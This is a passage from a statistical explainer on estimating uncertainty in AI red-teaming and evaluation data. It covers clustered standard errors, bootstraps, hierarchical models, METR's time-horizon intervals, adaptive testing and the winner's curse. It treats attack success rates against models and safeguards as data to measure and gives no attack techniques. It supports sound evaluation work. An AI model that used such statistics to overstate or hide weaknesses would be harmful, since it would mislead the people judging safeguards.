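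The simulated clustering was also strong, with settings that imply a median ρ of about 0.59, compared with the illustrative 0.2 for the 40 users. The results are therefore good evidence against relying on the clustered formula in small datasets, but weaker evidence that this Bayesian model would work on red-teaming data. Bowyer and colleagues accept the simpler methods for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but thousands of attempts from six users still count as a small dataset when the data are clustered.

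### One user who dominates the data

A large number of users can also be misleading if one of them supplies much of the data. The pooled success rate is a weighted average of the users' own rates, with each user's share of the attempts as the weight w. Suppose that results within each user are perfectly correlated, so that each user contributes a single outcome with variance σ². Then

variance of the pooled rate = σ² × Σw².

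With k equally active users, each weight is 1/k and the variance is σ²/k. Setting the two expressions equal gives

effective number of users = 1 / Σw².

The most active user on Crucible supplied 17.6% of the attempts, which adds 0.176², or 0.031, to the sum of squared shares. The effective number therefore can't exceed 1/0.031, the limit of about 32 given earlier. If the other 1,673 users had all made the same number of attempts, the effective number would be 31.9, and any inequality among them would lower it.

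Perfect correlation between a user's attempts is the worst case. If the correlation is ρ, the variance of the mean over n attempts is σ² × [(1 − ρ)/n + ρΣw²], where σ² is the variance of a single attempt and w is each user's share of the attempts. At ρ = 0.1, Crucible's 214,271 attempts would provide no more information about users in general than 318 independent attempts.

The standard error may depend on even fewer users. If each user's results are perfectly correlated and the other users are equally active, the top user accounts for about 99% of the variance of the pooled rate. The data contain only one user that active, so they can't show how much such users differ.

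Suppose the dominant user, who contributes a share w of the data, has a success rate that differs from the true rate by e, while the other users average out to the true rate. The pooled rate is then wrong by w × e. The standard error formula uses the difference between the dominant user's rate and the pooled rate, which that user has already pulled towards their own, so the standard error is w(1 − w)e. In a significance test, the pooled rate is therefore 1/(1 − w) standard errors from the true rate.

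If the dominant user supplies half of the data, the estimate is about two standard errors from the truth, close to the cutoff of 1.96. This fits a simulation by MacKinnon and colleagues in which one cluster held half the sample. A 5% test rejected true hypotheses more often as the number of clusters grew, with the rejection rate approaching 50% at 201 clusters. If the dominant user supplies 17.6% of the data, the estimate is only 1.2 standard errors from the truth, and the test would reject far less often than the nominal 5%.

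CV₃ helps because leaving out the dominant user reveals the full error. In a test where the largest cluster held almost 53% of the observations, CV₃ still rejected true hypotheses too often, but much less often than the other versions. Very small clusters do little harm, so a sample with 25 large clusters and 15 tiny ones behaves much like one with only the 25 large clusters.

For these reasons, MacKinnon and colleagues recommend always reporting the number of clusters and their median and maximum size.

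### Heavy-tailed activity

Extremely active users are to be expected on many platforms, because activity follows a power law. The share of users with more than t attempts falls roughly in proportion to t^(−α), and a smaller α means more very active users. If α is below 2, the variance of activity is infinite, and the most active user doesn't become negligible as the sample grows, because larger samples tend to include users who are even more active.

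Chiang, Sasaki and Wang (2023), in *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data*, prove when the usual method fails. They assume that clusters are independent draws from one population, that the average cluster size is finite, and that cluster totals have a tail index α with 1 < α ≤ 2, where α = 2 includes totals with finite variance. Under these and some technical conditions, the estimate's error divided by its clustered standard error approaches a normal distribution if and only if α = 2. Heavy-tailed cluster sizes lead to heavy-tailed totals when results within a cluster are related.

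When α is below 2, the cutoff of 1.96 no longer gives a 5% rate of false rejections, even with unlimited data. In the paper's illustration, a test at the nominal 5% level rejects true hypotheses 5.3% of the time at α = 1.75, 8.7% at 1.5 and 25% at 1.25. Common methods of resampling clusters also fail.

To see how often this matters, Chiang and colleagues examined 31 articles that used clustered standard errors on public data, all from two leading economics journals. A statistical test rejected α = 2 for at least one regression in 24 of them. This suggests that the problem is common in economics, but it doesn't show that those 24 articles reached wrong conclusions.

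Crucible may have the same problem. Earlier theory guaranteed a normal distribution if the square of the largest cluster's size, divided by the total sample size, shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. That ratio is about 6,600 for Crucible, while only five of the 31 economics articles had a ratio of 1,000 or more. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a high ratio is a reason to doubt the normal approximation but doesn't prove that it fails. A limit on attempts per user would rule out infinite variance, but the normal approximation could still be poor if the limit is very high.

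One remedy is to give every cluster the same total weight, so that no single user dominates. In simulations with 50 clusters and very heavy-tailed sizes, a 5% test rejected true null hypotheses 27.2% of the time with the usual method and 7.3% with equal weights. However, equal weights change the estimand from the pooled rate (16.5% in the earlier example of ten users) to the average of user rates (6%).

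Keeping only a random selection of each heavy user's attempts makes cluster sizes more equal, but it shifts the pooled rate if heavy users succeed more often than others.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates how much of the variation comes from each source. For an attempt with success probability p, a simple version is

log[p / (1 − p)] = μ + user effect + session effect + scenario effect.

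The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. The constant μ sets the overall level. Each effect comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and the model estimates a separate standard deviation for users, sessions and scenarios. If the standard deviation is large for users and small for scenarios, recruiting more users would probably improve precision more than writing new scenarios.

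The model estimates each user's success rate by partial pooling, which combines the user's own results with everyone else's. The arithmetic is easiest with a beta distribution in place of the normal one. If the average rate is 5% and ρ is 0.2, the estimate for a user with s successes in n attempts is

(s + 0.2) / (n + 4).

A user who succeeds on their only attempt gets an estimate of 24% instead of 100%. A user with no successes in 25 attempts gets 0.7% instead of zero. A user with 25 successes in 100 attempts gets 24.2%, close to the observed 25%, because 100 attempts are enough to outweigh the group average.

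The model also gives separate rates for a typical user, whose user effect is zero, and for the population average, which is the mean over all users. Suppose the typical user succeeds 1% of the time and user effects have a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale. The population average is then about 4.4%, because a user's rate can be far above 1% but at most 1 percentage point below it. Converting μ into a probability and reporting it as the attack success rate would understate the average by a factor of more than four. The population average also differs from the pooled rate.

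Several groups have applied such models to AI tests. HiBayES, a 2025 framework from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, fits hierarchical Bayesian models to nested evaluation data and is intended to work even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. NIST's AI 800-3 report (February 2026) uses generalised linear mixed models, which include the logistic model above. In a Bayesian study of prompt injection tests, Llewellyn and colleagues (2025) found that allowing for variation in a model's outputs can make differences between models less definite, although some differences remained clear.

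These models gain precision by adding assumptions. The simple version assumes that attempts within a session are independent once the three effects are known, which leaves out learning, and that a user's skill helps equally on every scenario. Similarly, MacKinnon and colleagues note that a good teacher may help some pupils more than others, in which case a single classroom effect doesn't account for all the dependence. Adding an effect for each combination of user and scenario would relax the assumption about skill, but it needs more data.

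Another assumption is that the number of attempts is unrelated to the user effect. Estimates can be biased if skilled users persist longer or stop sooner than others. The normal distribution also rules out users who could never succeed. With few users, the estimated spread between them depends heavily on the prior, so an analyst should check whether other reasonable priors change the conclusion.

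### When one number per user is enough

The analyst can often calculate each user's success rate and treat those rates as the data. If the k rates have standard deviation S, the interval is their average plus or minus t × S/√k, where t comes from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Each user's rate already reflects any dependence among that user's attempts, including learning from one attempt to the next.

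When every user makes the same number of attempts, treating each user's rate as a single observation gives exactly the same interval as the clustered formula with the common correction. When the numbers differ, this method still works if the estimand is the average of user rates and the users are independent draws from the population of interest. In the six-user example, the average of user rates is 21.7% with a standard error of 9.5 points, while the pooled rate is 20% with a standard error of 7.7 points.

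If every user attacks both models, the analyst can compare the models by calculating one difference per user and applying the same formula to the differences.

Reducing each user's results to a single rate still requires enough users for the average rate to be roughly normally distributed, and more users are needed when successes are rare. It also doesn't remove dependence between users. If everyone worked on the same few scenarios, all their rates depend on how difficult those scenarios were, so a claim about new scenarios requires two-way clustering or a hierarchical model. If several users belong to one campaign, the analyst should calculate one number for the campaign instead of one per user.

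## How should clustered test data be bootstrapped?

The bootstrap measures uncertainty by drawing many artificial datasets, called resamples, from the real one and checking how much the result varies between them. It works for almost any rate, including some with no simple standard error formula, such as success within ten attempts.

In the ordinary bootstrap, the tester draws individual results at random with replacement until the resample is as large as the original dataset, then recalculates the rate. The tester repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the recalculated rates as the interval.

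Resampling single attempts gives an interval of 12% to 28% for the six users from the previous section, who succeeded in 20 of 100 attempts. This is almost the same as the interval from the formula that ignores clustering. Users A and F supplied 14 of the 20 successes. A new test with six other users might include no attackers that good, or it might include four. But nearly every resample contains about ten attempts by A and about 20 by F, so the resamples vary much less than real repetitions of the test would.

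### Drawing whole users

The cluster bootstrap draws users instead of attempts. With G users, it works as follows:

1. Draw G users at random with replacement.
2. Keep all the attempts of each drawn user. If the same user comes up twice, include two copies and treat them as different people.
3. Recalculate the chosen rate.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times.
5. Sort the recalculated rates and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

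In the example, A succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, B in 0 of 10, C in 1 of 20, D in 3 of 20, E in 2 of 20 and F in 8 of 20. The table shows the original data and three possible resamples.

| Users drawn | Successes | Attempts | Pooled rate | Average of user rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E, F (original) | 20 | 100 | 20% | 21.7% |
| A, C, C, D, F, F | 27 | 110 | 24.5% | 27.5% |
| B, B, C, D, E, E | 8 | 100 | 8% | 6.7% |
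| A, A, B, E, F, F | 30 | 90 | 33.3% | 35% |

Six draws from six users have only 6⁶ = 46,656 possible outcomes, so we can list them all. The middle 95% of the pooled rates runs from 7.3% to 35.6%. The clustered formula gave a similar interval, 6.1% to 33.9%, but the bootstrap interval extends further above 20% than below it because a few users are much more successful than the rest.

Both intervals are too narrow for so few users because the percentile method has no small-sample correction. The formula, which has one, gave 0.1% to 39.9%. One remedy is to use the standard deviation of the resampled rates as a standard error and multiply it by a value from the t distribution. Another is to calculate a t-statistic in every resample and use the percentiles of those statistics, which MacKinnon and colleagues consider better in theory. They suggest 9,999 or 99,999 resamples where computing time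 allows. More resamples make the calculation more exact but add no information about users.

### Drawing attempts again within each user

For a simple average, drawing users and then drawing attempts within each user counts some of the variation twice.

Suppose each of G users makes m attempts. As with repeated runs of benchmark questions, the variance of the overall rate has two parts,

σ_b² / G + σ_w² / (Gm),

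where σ_b² is now the variance between users' true rates and σ_w² the variance of single results around a user's own rate.

A user's observed rate differs from their true rate by luck, so observed rates have a variance of σ_b² + σ_w²/m. Drawing whole users reproduces that variance and divides it by G, which gives the correct total (apart from a small-sample factor of (G − 1)/G). Drawing attempts again within each user adds fresh luck to rates that already contain some:

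variance with both draws ≈ σ_b² / G + 2σ_w² / (Gm).

The table applies this to the 40 users who made 25 attempts each, with a 5% success rate and ρ = 0.2. The true standard error is 1.66 percentage points.

| What the tester draws | Typical bootstrap standard error |
|---|---|
| Attempts, ignoring users | 0.69 points |
| Users, keeping all their attempts | 1.64 points |
| Users, then attempts within each | 1.75 points |
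| Attempts within each of the same 40 users | 0.60 points |

The double counting has little effect here because most of the variation comes from differences between users. If all users had the same true rate, the standard error from both draws would be nearly 40% too large. The last row is suitable only for claims about these 40 users. If the data also have sessions, drawing whole users is still enough, because it keeps each user's sessions and all the dependence within them intact.

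### How METR resamples tasks

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. As of March 2026, its test had about 230 tasks from about 80 families, and each model usually attempted each task eight times (METR, 2026). METR reports each model's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For each resample, it recalculates the weights that stop large families from dominating, refits the curve that relates success to task length, and calculates a new time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, used the same three levels of resampling.

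For a simple average, this design would count the variation between tasks in a family about twice and the variation between attempts about three times, making METR's intervals somewhat too wide. However, the time horizon is not a simple average, and the second draw, which resamples tasks within a family, has no effect when a family has only one task.

The resampling also makes the intervals too narrow by treating each task's human completion time as exact, although METR estimates it from a few people's attempts or from expert judgement. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty and found that the intervals widened by 14%.

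The intervals for the strongest models are wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, reduced the Opus 4.6 estimate by 40%, almost entirely because of a handful of AI research engineering tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

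When METR (2026) enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the new estimates generally fell within the old intervals. This supports the method only mildly, because most of the tasks were in both versions.

A bootstrap can't reveal a mistake that every resample repeats. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had raised its time-horizon estimates for recent models, and some fell by up to 20%. Resampling had not revealed the error because METR had fitted every resample in the same way.

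### When users and scenarios cross

If many users attack the same scenarios, resampling only users leaves out the uncertainty about scenarios. The pigeonhole bootstrap, which Art Owen published in 2007, resamples users and scenarios separately and keeps the drawn users' attempts at the drawn scenarios. If it draws a user twice and a scenario three times, it counts that user's attempts at that scenario six times.

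*Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* (Bakshy and Eckles, 2013) uses a version of the bootstrap that is easier to run on very large datasets. Each user and each item receives a random weight with a mean and variance of 1, and each result's weight is the product of its user's weight and its item's weight.

This method tends to overstate uncertainty, because it counts variation that is specific to one combination of user and scenario three times. In the six-user example, the squared surpluses summed to 50 for users, 54 for scenarios and 40 for combinations. The two-way formula subtracts the 40, which gives a standard error of 8.0 points. The bootstrap in effect adds it:

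√(50 + 54 + 40) / 100 = 12.0 points.

The gap is so large because each user tried only one or two scenarios. It shrinks when every user tries many scenarios and every scenario has many users.

Bakshy and Eckles tested these methods on data from Facebook, where both worked. They randomly split identically treated users into two groups and tested whether the groups clicked at different rates, so any significant difference was a Type I error. They made 500 such comparisons for each of three datasets, with 500 reweightings per comparison. The table describes a random 1% of the users in each dataset.

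| Dataset | Users | Items | Average number of results sharing a user | Average number of results sharing an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 4,515,816 | 317,159 | 18.5 | 6,626 |
| Search results | 908,339 | 1,362,061 | 35.5 | 544 |
| News Feed stories | 545,218 | 326,831 | 20.3 | 1,333 |

A correct test at the 5% level would have found a significant difference in about 5% of the comparisons.

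| What the bootstrap draws | Type I error rate at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Single results | Far above 5%, and nearly 50% for search results after two weeks |
| Items only | Often above 5% |
| Users only | About 5% |
| Users and items | Below 5% |

The errors from resampling individual results, or only items, grew as the data covered more days, because the same users and items kept returning. This happened even with hundreds of thousands of users.

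Resampling only users worked well because both groups saw much the same items. An unusually attractive advertisement raised the click rate in both groups, so its effect mostly cancelled in the comparison. Bakshy and Eckles then simulated a treatment that helped some items and harmed others but had no effect on average. With about 2,500 users, 199 advertisements and a click rate near 2%, resampling only users gave a Type I error rate of 12.5% when these item-level effects were moderate. Resampling both users and items kept the rate slightly below 5%. They also tested the case where the two groups see different items, but withdrew those results after finding a software error.

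A safeguard could easily resemble the simulated treatment by blocking attacks in some scenarios and not in others. Estimating how well it works in new scenarios would then require both draws. Estimating a single attack success rate would also require both, because without a second group to compare, the scenarios' effects don't cancel out.

### Cutting long sessions into blocks

A tester with one session of 500 turns has only one cluster to resample. The block bootstrap instead cuts the session into overlapping blocks of consecutive turns, draws blocks at random with replacement, and joins them until the new session is as long as the original. This preserves the dependence between turns within each block and breaks it only where blocks join. (Some statisticians also use "block bootstrap" for drawing whole clusters.)

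The blocks have to be much longer than the dependence lasts. The table shows how much too small the typical standard error is in a long session if the correlation between turns fades steadily with the distance between them.

| Turns per block | Neighbouring turns correlated at 0.35 | Neighbouring turns correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% too small | 77% too small |
| 10 | 4% too small | 38% too small |
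| 25 | 2% too small | 19% too small |
| 100 | under 1% too small | 5% too small |

Longer blocks preserve more dependence, but a session of 500 turns contains only five separate blocks of 100, so the estimate becomes very noisy. The block bootstrap also assumes that turns follow the same pattern throughout the session. If the attacker improves halfway through, mixing early and late blocks produces sessions that could never have happened.

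Blocks from one session can't capture how sessions or users differ, and Schessl's results suggest that those lasting differences can matter more than the dependence between neighbouring turns. When there are enough users, resampling whole users is better because it preserves both kinds of dependence.

### Comparing models and counting repeated attempts

If the same users attack two models, each resample should use the same draw of users for both. The tester calculates the difference between the two success rates for each resample and builds the interval from these differences. Drawing users separately for each model would discard the pairing. In the six-user example, pairing reduced the standard error of the difference from 8.6 to 2.3 points. METR resamples separately for each model, so its published intervals can overlap even when one model reliably does better on the same tasks. If each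 user attacked only one of the two models, the tester should draw users separately within each group.

To bootstrap the rate of success within k attempts, the tester first records whether each unit had a success in its first k attempts, then resamples whole units. The unit is the scenario if software generates the attacks and the claim extends to new scenarios, or the user if the claim is about new attackers. The attempts have to stay in order if attackers learn as they go.

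Resampling attempts within each unit can shift the bootstrap estimates away from the original estimate. Suppose half of the scenarios have exactly one success in ten attempts and the other half have none. The observed share of scenarios with at least one success is then 50%. If the tester redraws ten attempts with replacement from a scenario with one success, the resample misses that success 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A scenario with no successes can never gain one. The resampled rates therefore average about 33%, well below the observed 50%.

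Testers who use a fitted curve to extrapolate to more attempts, as the SABER method does, should refit the curve in every resample. Otherwise the interval leaves out the uncertainty in the curve's shape, which may be the largest part of the total uncertainty.

### The wild cluster bootstrap for few users

With few users, resamples can differ greatly from the original data. In the six-user example, they contain from 60 to 120 attempts. MacKinnon and colleagues report that drawing whole clusters rejected true hypotheses far too often in some simulations and far too rarely in others.

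For linear regression, which includes averages and differences between averages, they recommend the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every cluster in every resample. The tester calculates how far each cluster's total departs from what the tested hypothesis predicts, then randomly keeps or reverses the sign of each departure. All of a user's results change sign together, which preserves the dependence between them.

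Suppose the hypothesis is that the two models attacked by the six users are equally vulnerable. Users A to F had 2, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 3 more successes against the first model than against the second. If the hypothesis is true, and departures in either direction are equally likely, each difference could just as well have had the opposite sign. Six users give 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs. For each pattern, the tester divides the difference between the models by its clustered standard error, then counts the patterns in which the result is at least as far from zero as the observed value of 3.5.

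This happens in only four of the 64 patterns. The five nonzero differences must be all plus or all minus, and B's zero can take either sign without effect. The p-value is therefore 6.25%, which is not significant at the 5% level, although the corrected formula's interval of 1.6 to 14.4 points excludes zero. With only five users who show any difference, this version of the test can never produce a p-value below 6.25%, however large the differences are. MacKinnon and colleagues describe an alternative that multiplies each departure by one of six values instead of two, which allows many more patterns.

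To get an interval, the tester repeats the test for a range of possible differences and keeps those that it doesn't reject.

Reversing signs works best when users' departures from the average are roughly symmetrical. With attack success rates they often aren't, since most users may fall slightly below a low average while a few are far above it. The method can also fail when very few users received a safeguard, and with only one protected user it may almost never detect an effect. If the testers chose that user at random, they can instead recalculate the difference as if each other user in turn had been the protected one, and see how unusual the actual result is. MacKinnon and colleagues find that this approach works well when clusters are similar and numerous, but poorly when the protected users are much more or less active than the others.

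*Cluster-Robust Bootstrap Inference in Quantile Regression Models* (Hagemann, 2015) presents a related method for medians and other percentiles that performed well in simulations with few or uneven clusters. It could suit a question about the median number of messages per session.

### One user with a large share of the attempts

Crucible's most active user made 17.6% of the attempts. If a tester repeatedly draws 1,674 users with replacement, this user is missing from about 37% of the resamples, appears once in another 37% and twice in 18%. If none of the user's attempts succeeded, the pooled rates in those three cases would centre on about 2.39%, 1.97% and 1.67%. The distribution of resampled rates could then have several peaks, which MacKinnon and colleagues treat as a sign that the bootstrap is unreliable. A tester can easily check for these peaks by plotting the resampled rates.

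The CV₃ standard error from the previous section, also called the cluster jackknife, is computed by leaving out one cluster at a time. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*, tested it on simulated data with 50 clusters, whose sizes matched the number of companies incorporated in each US state. Delaware held 108,538 of the 205,566 observations. They assigned a treatment with no effect to Delaware and to between one and 47 other clusters, then tested for an effect at the 5% level.

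In this test, also mentioned in the previous section, the jackknife did much better than the usual clustered standard error. Its error rate was below 7% when between 20 and 41 clusters received the treatment. The most accurate method used jackknife calculations inside a wild cluster bootstrap, and its error rate never exceeded 9%. That method was less able to detect real effects in other simulations with uneven clusters, so MacKinnon and colleagues tentatively recommend a different combination for general use. In a simulation with 84 clusters of less extreme sizes, the recommended combination had an error rate of 4.97%, compared with 9.04% for the usual standard error and 5.49% for the jackknife.

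These simulations tested single coefficients in linear regressions with several variables and normally distributed noise. They are good evidence for preferring jackknife methods when one user dominates the data, but the exact error rates may differ when successes are rare.

### Related users and missing successes

Drawing users separately assumes they are independent. If users A and F worked together, the tester should draw them as one campaign. Their combined surplus is 8 successes, and the clustered standard error rises from 7.1 to 9.1 points. Drawing campaigns still leaves out the effect of any briefing or judge that all users shared.

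If every attempt failed, the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%, like the clustered formula's, because the bootstrap only resamples observed outcomes. The tester then needs a Wilson interval based on the number of users.

The same problem occurs in a milder form when only one user succeeds, for example one of 40. About 36% of resamples leave that user out, and very few include them more than three times. The percentile interval for the share of users who succeed therefore runs from 0% to 7.5%, while the Wilson interval has an upper limit of 12.9%.

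### What evaluation software resamples

Software for evaluating AI models may offer cluster resampling but not use it by default. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that reads results from two common evaluation tools, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM. For one model's success rate, the library's standard function uses formulas that assume independent results. For continuous scores, it uses the ordinary bootstrap. The function for comparing two models on the same items builds an interval by bootstrapping their score differences on each item. To resample whole clusters, the tester has to call a separate function, `cluster_ci`.

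Chandrahas designed that function mainly for repeated answers to one question and for questions that share a passage. The library's standard table has columns for the item, model, score, benchmark subset and repeated sample, but none for the user, session or campaign. Testers with red-teaming data would have to record those themselves and choose which to resample.

MacKinnon and colleagues point to `boottest` for the wild cluster bootstrap. It is a fast package for Stata and Julia that also works from R and Python, and it includes the version of that method they tentatively recommend.

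## What does adaptive testing do to error rates?

The intervals and bootstraps in the last two sections assume that testers decide what to test, and when to stop, before they see any results. But red-teamers usually follow up whatever looks promising, stop once they have found something, and report the attacks that worked best. These habits often shift the estimate itself.

### Steered tests measure what the tester can find

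When testers move attempts towards weak scenarios, the failure rate they measure is their yield (failures found per attempt). In the earlier example, such a shift raised the measured rate from 5% to 7.4%. The failure rate in use instead weights each scenario by its share of real use.

Such a search can still be the better way to find failures. Suppose people use a system equally often in ten scenarios, and it fails on 5% of attempts in one scenario and never in the others, so its failure rate in use is 0.5%. Three testers have 100 attempts each. One splits them evenly across the scenarios. The other two make two attempts in every scenario, then each sees what looks like a near miss in a different scenario and spends the remaining 80 attempts there. Only one of these two has picked the scenario where the system fails.

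| Tester | Attempts in the weak scenario | Expected failure rate in the test | Chance of finding no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 10 | 0.5% | 60% |
| Steered, right scenario | 82 | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| Steered, wrong scenario | 2 | 0.1% | 90% |

In this example, a tester whose hunch is right reports a failure rate eight times the rate in actual use, but almost never misses the weakness. Steering tests toward the hunch beats splitting them evenly if the hunch is right more than about a third of the time. A random guess would be right only a tenth of the time, so the advantage depends on the tester's judgement being well above chance.

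In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) conclude that arbitrary adaptive sampling can't be used to test a model's average performance. They ask instead whether the model has a failure mode, which they define as a group of inputs that makes up more than some minimum share of use and on which the model's average score falls below a threshold. Adaptive testing suits that question. Showing that one such group exists proves that the model isn't robust. A search that finds nothing is good evidence of robustness only if the tester would probably have found a failure mode if there was one, and the tester in the last row of the table would not have.

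### Software fuzzing shows how large the bias can be

Software engineers have measured a similar problem in fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find bugs. A blackbox fuzzer generates inputs the same way throughout. A greybox fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and tries variations on it, so its chance of finding a particular bug changes as it runs.

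When a campaign has found no bugs, engineers want to know the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input will reveal one. They can't measure this directly, so they estimate an upper limit, which is the chance that the next input reaches new code. A standard method divides the number of code elements reached exactly once by the number of inputs. It is borrowed from ecologists, who estimate how many species they haven't yet seen.

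Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in greybox campaigns. They attribute this to adaptive bias, in which the chance of discovering a specific error rises during the campaign. If an engineer stops when the estimated risk is low enough, the actual risk may not fall to that level without a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

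This bias seems to run in the opposite direction from the one in the table, but the two affect estimates of different quantities. The earlier attacker had a 1% chance of success on each of the first 50 attempts and 10% on each of the next 50, for an overall rate of 5.5%. That rate is probably too high for ordinary users, who aren't searching for weaknesses. It is too low for the attacker's next attempt, because it includes the early attempts made with less knowledge.

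Correcting for adaptive bias has proved difficult. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) ran twenty 24-hour greybox fuzzing campaigns on each of eight programs and compared three estimators with the rate at which the fuzzer later reached new code.

| Estimator | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Reset | About 2,600 times too low |
| Mean local | About 70 times too high |
| Mean local, adjusted for code elements that appear together | About 33 times too high |

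The reset estimator was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and by nearly 200,000 on one. The mean local estimators err in the safer direction, by being too high. This is partly because they assign each saved input a 50% chance of leading to new code until the fuzzer has tried it.

Waiting may help. *STADS* (2018), which set out the comparison between testing and species discovery, showed a clear adaptive bias in the first 48 hours of one campaign, and the bias shrank as discoveries slowed. It may not shrink steadily, however. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, warn that it could level off or grow again. In a study plan published before the results, they propose to measure it by running a greybox and a blackbox fuzzer from the same starting inputs:

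adaptive bias at input n = (new elements the greybox fuzzer reaches with its next input) − (new elements the blackbox fuzzer reaches with its next input).

A red team could make a similar comparison by giving a second group the same starting prompts and a fixed plan. The difference in yield would show how much the first group gained by adapting.

### Stopping at the first success inflates the reported rate

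Even if every attempt has the same chance of success, a tester can get the wrong rate by choosing when to stop. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. A campaign stops at its first success, on attempt K, and reports a success rate of 1/K. The chance that the first success comes on attempt k is (1 − p)^(k−1) × p, so the average report is

average of 1/K = p × [1 + (1 − p)/2 + (1 − p)²/3 + …] = p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p).

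The last step uses the series x + x²/2 + x³/3 + … = ln[1/(1 − x)], with x = 1 − p. If the true rate is 10%, the average reported rate is 0.1 × 2.303 / 0.9, or 25.6%.

Lucky campaigns cause most of the excess. One campaign in ten succeeds on the first attempt, for a reported rate of 100%, and these campaigns contribute 10 percentage points to the average. Another 9% succeed on the second attempt, for a reported rate of 50%, and add 4.5 points. Unlucky campaigns can't offset these high rates, because a reported rate can't fall below zero. Only about 35% of campaigns have a reported rate below the true 10%.

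The relative error is larger for rarer failures. At a true rate of 1%, the average reported rate is 4.7%. At 0.1%, it is 0.69%, nearly seven times the true rate.

Pooling works much better. If m campaigns make N attempts in total, the pooled rate is m/N. The average campaign takes 1/p attempts, so with many campaigns N is close to m/p and m/N is close to p. With a true rate of 10%, the pooled rate averages about 11.0% over ten campaigns and 10.1% over 100. Leaving out the final attempt, which was bound to be a success, changes the estimate to (m − 1)/(N − 1) and removes the remaining bias entirely if there are at least two campaigns.

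The pool has to include abandoned campaigns. Suppose every campaign stops after 20 attempts if none has succeeded. About 12% of campaigns then end without a success. If the tester includes them, the pooled rate still approaches 10%. Leaving them out raises it to 13.8%, because they contain only failures.

Pooling also assumes that all campaigns have the same success rate. If half of them succeed on 19% of attempts and half on 1%, the average campaign's rate is 10%, but the weaker campaigns take 19 times as many attempts to succeed, on average. The pooled rate therefore approaches 1.9%, which accurately describes the attempts made but understates the average attacker's success rate.

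### Checking for significance again and again

Another kind of early stopping affects significance tests. In the running example, a developer states that the true failure rate is 3%. Suppose this is true and all attempts are independent. A tester who checks the claim once, after 1,000 attempts, has about a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it. A tester who checks after every 200 attempts, and stops as soon as the result is significant, has five chances to wrongly reject it.

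Each of the five results includes all the earlier attempts, so the chance of a false rejection is less than five times 5%. The table gives the rates for checks after equal batches of independent results, using the normal approximation.

| Number of checks | Chance of rejecting a true hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| No limit | 100% |

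In the last row, a tester who keeps checking the p-value indefinitely is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues use this case to show why ordinary tests don't suit adaptive audits. As results accumulate, the earlier ones make up a shrinking share of the total, so the test statistic keeps moving and, given unlimited time, crosses any fixed cutoff by chance.

Clustering raises the error rate further. With 40 users and ρ = 0.2, a test that ignored the clusters rejected a true null hypothesis about 42% of the time, even with only one check at the end. Earlier checks can only increase that rate.

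Stopping a test early leaves the error rate exactly as it would have been with the full test if no possible outcome of the remaining tests could change the verdict. In *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, Chen and Li (2026) audit updates to language models and stop only when this condition is met. In one of their experiments, this rule would have skipped 65% to 71% of the planned evaluations for updates that came from harmful training recipes.

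### The worst result found looks worse than it is

Red-team reports often highlight the most damaging prompt or scenario. It usually ranks first partly because of luck, which a fresh run won't repeat. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts 50 times each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 10%. The highest of the 20 observed rates will average 18.5%, but if the tester runs that prompt again, its expected rate is 10%. With 500 tries per prompt, the highest observed rate would average only about 12.5%, because observed rates would vary less by chance. The overestimate also shrinks if one prompt has a much higher true rate than the rest, since it would usually rank highest without help from chance.

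This can make a useless fix look effective. If a developer adds a safeguard that does nothing and reruns only the worst prompt, the prompt's success rate will fall from 18.5% to 10% on average, an apparent reduction of nearly half. Rerunning it on the old version at the same time would expose the mistake.

The best-documented examples come from tests of ability, where developers search for the prompt that gives the highest score. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, 2026) tuned prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions, using two automated search methods at four budgets each. They then scored every shortlisted prompt on a separate set of questions. Reporting the highest of those scores overstated performance by an average of 1.0 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the subject and search method. Adding a conventional confidence interval didn't correct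 this, because it was centred on the same inflated score.

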